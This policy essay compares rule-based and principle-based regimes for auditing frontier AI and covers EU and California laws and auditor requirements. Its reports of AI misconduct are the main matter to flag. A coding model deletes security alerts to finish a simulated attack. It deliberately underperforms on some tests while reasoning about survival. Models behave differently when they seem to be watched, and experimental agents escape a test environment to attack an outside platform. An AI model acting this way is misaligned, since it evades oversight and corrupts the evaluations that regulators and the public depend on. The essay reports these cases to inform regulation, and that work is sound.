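These failures need different remedies. Even if every employer had complied and the city had checked them all, the pooled ratios could still have hidden large gaps between jobs, and a better ratio would not have stopped employers from deciding that the law didn't apply to them. To fix the second problem, Wright and colleagues would make the law more specific by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues also want a public archive of audits, after finding that some companies had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

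### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers use the impact ratio as a proxy for what they care about but can't measure directly. Frontier AI laws use a different proxy, training compute, which is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for its main reporting duty.

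Compute is a practical basis for a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the law can apply before anyone has tested the model. An inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Training runs large enough to reach the thresholds cost too much for nearly all universities and small companies, so the thresholds leave them out.

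Thresholds based on training compute miss capable models that were trained with less of it. Training compute is commonly estimated by multiplying six operations by the number of active parameters (the numbers in the model that it uses to process a given piece of text) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The model still competed with leading American models of the time on many tests.

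As training methods improve, compute thresholds miss more of the models they were meant to cover. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. It will be just as dangerous, but the state laws will no longer cover a company that trains only models of that size. Developers can also improve a model with little or no extra training compute, by training a small model on a large one's answers or by giving a finished model more time to work on each problem. General thresholds can also miss specialized models. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

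As chips become cheaper, more companies will train ordinary products with over 10^26 operations, so the law will also cover models that nobody worries about. The threshold can also change what developers do. Wright and colleagues cite older research showing that a measurement becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions, especially close to the cut-off. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations has a reason to stay just below 10^26, as employers have a reason to aim for an impact ratio just above 0.8.

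Lawmakers expected some of this. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's training threshold and apply the same rules to models that fall below it but have similar abilities. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The thresholds are easier to defend as a way to choose which companies to examine more closely than as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

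### Tests that went out of date

The questions in a capability test can go out of date faster than a compute threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with a new coding model, describes changes to the company's hacking tests. In July 2025 OpenAI removed puzzles that had become trivial. It added new scenarios to its simulated computer networks in August, November and February. It has also stopped reporting results on high-school and college-level puzzles. Some of its older tests for harmful content had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so close to the top that the tests could barely distinguish between them.

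A statute that prescribed the college-level puzzles would now require a test whose designers consider it uninformative. Choosing a newer test might not have helped, because GPT-5.3-Codex's results varied widely between tests. It scored 90 percent on a public test of breaking into web applications and completed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated attacks, of which its predecessor had completed 53 percent. But it solved none of the longer attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out.

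The model also found shortcuts that the test's designers had missed. In one simulated attack, it set off so many alarms that the system blocked it. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw. A fixed protocol that recorded only whether the model reached its target would have counted this as an ordinary success, though the model's method arguably makes it more worrying than that.

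Test results are harder to trust if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the requester appeared to work at an AI lab.

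The effects were small on average, but the behavior has become harder to spot because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they recognize the person, as older ones sometimes did. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. If Chiodo is right, a published protocol could become steadily easier for models to recognize if it repeats the same questions in the same format each year.

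This evidence does not count against every specific testing rule. Irregular and Apollo both tested a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, and some attempts to break its safeguards used earlier models. A rule requiring outsiders to test the final version would have changed how this model was tested.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much broader requirement. Large online platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create, for instance to children or elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. Every year an outside auditor must judge whether each one complied and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

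The act doesn't specify how much a measure must reduce a risk to count as effective, so auditors have to choose criteria for each duty. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the platform gives them the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who accepts those benchmarks is largely checking whether the platform met its own targets, and a stricter auditor could find the same conduct inadequate. If one platform gets a positive opinion and another gets a negative one, the first isn't necessarily safer, because the auditors may have used different criteria. New York's auditors had the same problem on a smaller scale when they disagreed about which group to divide by, but readers could spot that error because the ratio came out above 1.

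### California's first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves large developers to decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a middle course, since lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives the government means to check them, which is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later.

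In their November 2026 report, Singer and colleagues still treated some basic matters as undecided, including how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort through incident reports. They also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. A year after it passed, the law is too new for anyone to know whether it has made models safer.

California's new AI safety law led to an argument about wording almost at once. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model's cyber capability reached "High". OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the Midas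 Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

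Even if we accept OpenAI's reading, the evidence is thin. The company acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. Elsewhere in the system card, it describes the model's performance in simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that a US government team saw the model make progress over tens of hours. This doesn't prove that the model crossed the threshold, because OpenAI had not yet settled where to set it.

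The case shows how a broad law can lead to a dispute over a specific rule that the company wrote for itself. SB 53 required OpenAI to keep its promises but did not require the safeguards themselves, and OpenAI was the first to interpret what it had promised. An auditor would have had to choose between the two readings before looking at any test results. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

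In November 2026 the state did sue OpenAI, over a different event. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and far broader than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. If this last allegation is true, California was not getting the evidence that "trust but verify" depends on.

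Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, now wanted California to pass a stricter law. One expert suggested that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Why these cases don't settle the argument

No government has tried a specific rule and a broad principle on the same companies at the same time. New York City's law covers a great many employers, most of which rent their software, while California's SB 53 covers a few developers that build their own models. The city had enforced its law weakly for two years when the Comptroller reported, and SB 53 is not yet a year old. Researchers can count missing audits in New York, but no comparable count exists of the dangers that a vague framework allowed a developer to overlook.

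An impact ratio above 1 or an audit based on random scores is wrong under any kind of regulation, so those findings hold without a comparison. It is much less certain that New York would have done better with a broad principle. Under a duty to "take reasonable care to avoid bias", employers could still have kept quiet about their tools, and officials who missed problems in a set of ratios would have had to make a harder judgment.

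A regulator could run a fairer test by giving several audit teams the same file on a fictional developer, with known faults planted in it, and asking half of them to apply detailed criteria and the other half a broad principle. It could then count how many faults each team found and how often teams given the same wording agreed, which would also show how much the result depended on who was in each team. The test would take a few months and cost far less than one year of AAL-3 auditing.

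## Who supplies the detail when a law states only a principle

When a law states only a principle, the developer decides which tests to run and what score is worrying, unless another body has settled this in advance. An auditor or a judge later accepts or rejects the developer's choice.

Lawmakers can leave the detail to four main groups. A regulator can organize a code of practice, or a standards body can write a technical standard. The law can require each developer to publish its own framework, as California's SB 53 does. Or the government can license private verifiers that use their own methods. Each option carries some risk of capture, in which the companies a body oversees come to control its decisions.

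| Where the detail goes | Who writes it | Who approves it | How fast it can change | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's code | Experts the regulator appoints, after hearing from companies and others | The regulator; in the EU, a board of member states also assesses it | Months; the first EU code took about nine | Developers, because a voluntary code needs their signatures |
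| Technical standards body | Committees of volunteers, many of them company employees | National standards bodies, by vote; in the EU, the Commission checks any that will carry legal weight | Years | Companies that can afford to send people to every meeting |
| Developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | Days | The developer controls it from the start |
| Licensed private verifier | The verifier | The agency that licenses it | Weeks or months | The developers that choose and pay it |

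The detail is quickest to update when it is in a text the developer controls. Standards bodies are slow partly because they give everyone a chance to object, which also makes them harder for one company to steer. A government can use more than one route, and the EU uses three for the same duty.

### One duty in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing. The Act does not name any protocols, and few standardized ones existed when it became law in 2024.

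The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds detail to the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter, and the Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. One drafter, Markus Anderljung, had argued alongside Schuett a year earlier that evaluation requirements should stay fairly abstract, and the chapter largely follows that advice.

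A developer that signs the chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework. The developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

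The evaluations in the full assessment must meet a higher standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must draw out the model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art. These methods should minimize the chance that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, and they should match what a likely misuser could do. They include giving the model more computing time, adding tools and fine-tuning it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions.

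The developer in the earlier example, which tested a model's biological capabilities for two days with the safety filters on, would probably breach the Code, because a capable misuser might get around the filters and testers have to match what such a person could do. If the developer switched the filters off, hired biologists and still stopped after two days, the dispute would be over whether the testing was state of the art. That question is narrower than whether the developer took "reasonable care", since an auditor can compare the work with what other leading developers do. The standard also gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But if every leading developer stops after two days, a two-day test may well pass.

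The legislature left the pass mark to the Code, whose drafters left it to each developer. Developers define their own tiers of systemic risk, explain them, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, must get unredacted access to the Framework and any update within five business days. It can read and question the pass mark the developer chose.

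Technical standards are supposed to come last. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat it as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard appears. None yet covers the duty to evaluate models, so for now the Code and the developers' own frameworks supply all the detail.

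### What signing the Code gives a developer

Developers that sign the Code can rely on the chapter to show that they meet their duties, according to the European Commission's page about the Code. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that developers that don't sign may use other methods but have to persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

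A developer could sign the Code, follow every measure in it, and still fail to persuade the Commission that it complies with Article 55. The Code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although people sometimes say that signing the Code provides one.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff a few days before that date, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Broad principles need close oversight, which 36 people cannot give every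 developer at once.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says they went to dozens of companies. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. By early December, requests for information had been reported, but no fines or recalls.

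Two of the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organizations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It may not apply to OpenAI's, because the agents were experimental and the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market. Signatories of the Code accept that they should also manage risk during development, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

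### Late standards delayed the high-risk rules

The AI Act has separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Many of these requirements are principles, for instance that a system be appropriately accurate and robust. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to turn them into technical standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

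In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the delay would ensure that "standards, specifications and guidelines" were ready first, according to see.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the Commission could bring the rules forward if it decided that adequate standards or guidance existed, and that many systems would then have to comply within six months.

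Legislators preferred fixed dates, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The start date for rules on stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules were due to start.

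The fixed dates remove an incentive to delay. Companies employ many of the people on standards committees, and a law that waits for a standard gives those companies a reason to let the work drag on. But if the standards are late again, the rules could start without agreed detail unless legislators grant another delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* offers some reassurance, since it reports that several drafts went out for public consultation in the spring of 2026 and others were in final approval.

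The duties in Article 55 started on time because they did not depend on a standard. The Code was written by a small group of appointed drafters who could hear objections and then decide, whereas a standards committee has to work toward consensus. The Code is vaguer than a good technical standard would be, but it was ready when developers needed it.

### Making developers declare their assumptions

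A law can set strict rules about who has to prove what without specifying the test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that studies the risks of advanced AI and favors halting its development.

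Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. For a model that already exists, this inference depends on three assumptions.

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not succeed at the real one.
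- The evaluators have drawn out what the model can do.

A developer that relied on a low score on the agency's 500 biology questions would have to argue that no model could help someone make a pathogen without answering those questions well. It might present a study in which people who failed the questions also failed in the laboratory. A reviewer could object that a model might help by fixing failed experiments from photographs, a skill the questions don't test. Under an ordinary reporting duty, the developer could publish the score and leave readers to notice the gap.

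Developers also use evaluations to predict what their next models will do. They look for a precursor, a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop if they find it. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method, including that the dangerous ability requires the precursor and that the precursor will appear early enough for a test to catch it.

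The second of these can be put as a formula. Suppose evaluators test each time training compute has grown by a factor of r. If the precursor appears at compute C₁ and the dangerous ability at C₂, they can be sure of a warning only if

C₂ / C₁ > r

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tests each time compute doubles, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 operations. The precursor appears at 4.5 × 10^25 and the dangerous ability at 7 × 10^25, so the test at 4 finds neither and the test at 8 finds both. Testing after every 50 percent increase, at 4, 6 and 9 × 10^25, would have caught the precursor at 6, before the dangerous ability appeared. The developer would have to explain why it expects the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability to be wider than its testing interval. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently give a robust answer, because no method predicts the size of the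 gap or even whether there is one.

A developer that cannot justify an assumption would still have to run the evaluation, but nobody could use the result as evidence of safety beyond the particular tasks tested. The law could bar further development, and some deployments, if the developer's list of assumptions is missing or reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to conclude that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

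This proposal is much more demanding than its title suggests. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about people misusing a model, at least for existing models. They doubt that anyone can yet do so for a model that acts on its own, because it might deliberately do badly on the test or find routes to harm that people miss. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore stop much frontier development now, whatever the evaluation results. People who think developers should prove safety before they proceed will see this as the right result, while others will say that a requirement nobody can meet is a ban, and that a legislature should vote on a ban openly.

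A milder version would presume that the model has any dangerous ability the developer can't rule out, and require the safeguards that ability calls for. OpenAI did this voluntarily for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. This is a sensible default where good safeguards exist. It is less clear what safeguards to require for a model that might evade its developer's control.

The EU Code already includes a small part of the idea. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and justify the estimate, including its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The Code doesn't require an automatic halt if the estimate is weak.

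If developers had to declare their assumptions, a clerk could check that the list was published, but judging whether a justification is adequate would still take someone who could have designed the evaluation. The proposal would give that person something definite to examine, and a developer could no longer prevail by saying nothing.

### Private regulators with a public license

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose instead that private regulators write the detailed requirements. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses regulators that can show they will achieve them. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and lose their licenses if they fall short of the government's outcomes.

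Private regulators can pay higher salaries than a government agency and change a test without a rulemaking process. Because they compete, several methods are in use at once, so one bad set of test questions doesn't compromise every developer's evaluation. The government still needs experts, but to judge a few regulators rather than every model release.

The arrangement depends on outcomes the government can measure. An agency can measure the safety of self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose one private regulator's clients face a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, while a laxer rival's clients face 2 percent. The better regulator has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record over ten years, and the worse one about 82 percent. Their records would probably look identical for a decade, so the government would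 have to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped private regulators would supply.

The market would also be small. If there are five large developers, a private regulator that loses one client may lose a fifth of the possible business, and the client would know this. Requiring every private regulator to run a minimum set of tests would limit how far they could compete by being lenient, though the government would then have to write some of the detail itself.

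### California's SB 813

California spent 18 months on SB 813, a bill whose AI provisions began close to this idea and ended much weaker. The bill was originally about how long occupational therapists keep their records, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but in March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its contents with a plan for private AI certifiers.

| Version | Who designates the verifiers | Who writes the detail | What approval gives a developer |
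|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Each certifier, in a plan the Attorney General cannot modify | A defense against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The Attorney General, who also sets baseline requirements for plans | Each certifier | A presumption of due care, which evidence can overturn |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each verifier; the commission compares their work and gives advice | Certification without legal protection |
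| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission, in two tiers of standards | A way to show that it exceeds the legal minimum |
| Enacted September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Each verifier proposes its own methods | An audit that a court may consider |

The defense against injury claims gave developers their reason to volunteer, and opponents attacked it first. In its April 2025 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. Companies would even have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could later show they had acted intentionally.

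The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, for which the only penalty would be losing their designation. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Consumer lawyers argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already treat compliance with a good private standard as evidence of care. They saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims if the standard was bad.

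McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, so an injured person would have to produce evidence that the developer had been careless. By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. No single argument explains its removal. A coalition of consumer and children's groups had urged McNerney to drop the liability shield altogether. The Senate's appropriations committee had also warned that the presumption could make trials longer and more complicated, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

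The January version dropped the legal protection, and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that it "lacks clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, because a developer would now pay for certification and get little more than a good reputation. The next version offered clearer standards instead of legal protection. A seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers that wanted to go further. Supporters said that a standing commission could update its standards, while technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

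The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes this objection and suggests more staff or specialist working groups. The Chamber also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding in practice, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual procedure for public comment and court review. TechNet feared a patchwork of state schemes because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own.

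The procedural objection is stronger than the one about expertise. A standard that courts and customers treat as binding should go through the checks that apply to binding rules. As for expertise, the commission could have consulted outsiders, and it did not have to cover every industry in its first year.

On August 24, 2026, amendments removed the commission and the state standards. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent the next day, the Business Software Alliance welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. The alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that California was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which AI systems needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It preferred international standards bodies, which the Chamber said take "many years" to reach consensus.

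Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will judge them against criteria it has not yet written. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify existing standards.

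No developer has to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The alliance complained that the law does not say who formally identifies a standard, and that companies may feel pressure to buy audits to use in their defense. That pressure may be the main reason any developer uses the scheme.

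Illinois will require large developers to buy an audit, while California will designate auditors but not require developers to hire them. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would combine the two approaches. According to the Assembly committee, a federal center would license verification organizations and set their standards of practice, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The draft comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than anything California has enacted.

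## What current laws and agreements require of an auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, with yearly audits beginning in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7, but the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that he signed it on a Monday, which was July 6.

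Two California laws about AI auditors took their final form on September 9, 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors and sets rules for their conduct. The second, SB 813, originally would have given certified developers legal protection, but now only lets a state agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

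The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require large developers to get a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frontier AI frameworks. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
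|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts | The team together must have the knowledge and skills the audit needs | Agency must consider whether staff have "sufficient technical expertise" | Same as Illinois | A federal official reviews methods and staff qualifications |
| Forbidden ties | A financial interest in either direction | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; recent work for the developer on the subject of the audit | Operational or management dependence on the developer | Same as Illinois | Must be independent of the AI industry; regulations to supply the details |
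| Payment | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | "Reasonable compensation" allowed; no express ban on outcome-contingent fees | Market rates, but not according to the result | Same as Illinois | Left to regulations |
| Access | "Materials reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | No right of access | No right of access | Adds records, staff and systems | Unredacted records, staff and systems; security rules must be narrow |
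| Report contents | Compliance, deviations, internal controls, methods, audit staff and their conflicts | Scope, results, evidence, suggested fixes and limitations | IVO's own yearly report on its methods and funding changes | As Illinois, but only for the developer's framework | Adequacy of safety measures, weaknesses and corrective actions |
| Legal force | Mandatory; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | No duty to be audited; unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits | Voluntary; a court may consider the audit | Bill; fines up to $1 million a day | Bill; fines up to $1 million a day |
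| Start | January 1, 2028 | Register by January 1, 2029 | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its license |

### What the auditor has to judge

An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, and send the state summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor may not have to check them unless the developer's framework makes promises about them. Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering the act's requirements in general, which is broader than the statute's wording.

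The act doesn't define "substantially". Suppose a framework promises six tests before each release, and the developer runs five on time and the sixth a week after release. Auditors could disagree about whether this is substantial compliance. But an auditor who considered the late test a "material deviation" would have to describe it, so a reader could see what happened even if the auditor found substantial compliance.

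The auditor doesn't have to decide whether six tests were enough, so a developer that sets itself easy targets and meets them can get a clean report. However, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation and is narrower, because it covers only the framework.

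The bill's IVOs would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a principle, and a fairly permissive one if an IVO applies it literally.

Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, but even with all its safeguards there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the benefits are 20 times as large. At a 10 percent chance, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the model would still pass. The developer wouldn't have to add a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk, since the benefits already outweigh the expected harm. An IVO could reasonably give more weight to mass deaths than this calculation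 does, but the bill doesn't set the weights. The bill also requires an estimate of economic benefits, and people who test models for dangerous capabilities have no special skill in making one. Federal regulations could settle some of this, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments.

### How the texts describe competence

The "demonstrated competence" Illinois requires of an auditor includes "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. On a literal reading, a firm that once hired such experts has this experience even if none of them works on the current audit. The act sets no minimum number of experts or years, and it doesn't distinguish a specialist in biological weapons from one in computer security. The audit report must list the personnel involved, so outsiders may be able to judge the team afterward if the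 developer doesn't redact the names.

The developer chooses its auditor without needing anyone's approval in advance, though the Attorney General could presumably argue later that the choice didn't satisfy the act. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that developers consider firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms and might acquire the other expertise they need by 2028.

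AB 1405 is better on this point because its requirement applies to the people assigned to the audit, who must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialized expertise the subject requires. But the state won't test whether they do. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, the California laws it audits under, and its operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name any standards it applies and give the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. A firm with no certifications can still register. The state agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, but a client who sees a registration number in an advertisement may assume that it is.

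AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its competence and independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the professional code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accounting rules include general duties of competence and independence, so this isn't a complete exemption. But they weren't written with dangerous-capability tests in mind, so an accounting firm would have to decide for itself whether its duty of competence means hiring a virologist.

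SB 813 leaves most of the decision about who qualifies to the Government Operations Agency. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the agency must "consider" whether an applicant has sufficiently expert staff, can assess an AI system's risks, and can identify suitable metrics. The level of expertise required will depend on the criteria the agency writes.

The FRONTIER Act has the most thorough admission process. An applicant for an IVO license would submit its proposed tests, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, a procedure for checking that developers fix problems, and a plan for keeping its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, advised by expert panels on particular risks, would have to find every element of the plan adequate. An IVO could hire a specialist organization for part of an assessment, so a small company could get a license without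 employing its own biologists, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

The EU doesn't require a general compliance audit of frontier developers, but its Code of Practice sets conditions for the outsiders who evaluate their models. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, so an expert in hacking would not automatically qualify to test for biological risk. The Illinois wording doesn't make this distinction. Under the Code, evaluators also need skill and experience in model evaluation and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

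The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

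Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI, be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and be independent of every AI developer, not just the one whose model they evaluate.

### Which ties the texts forbid

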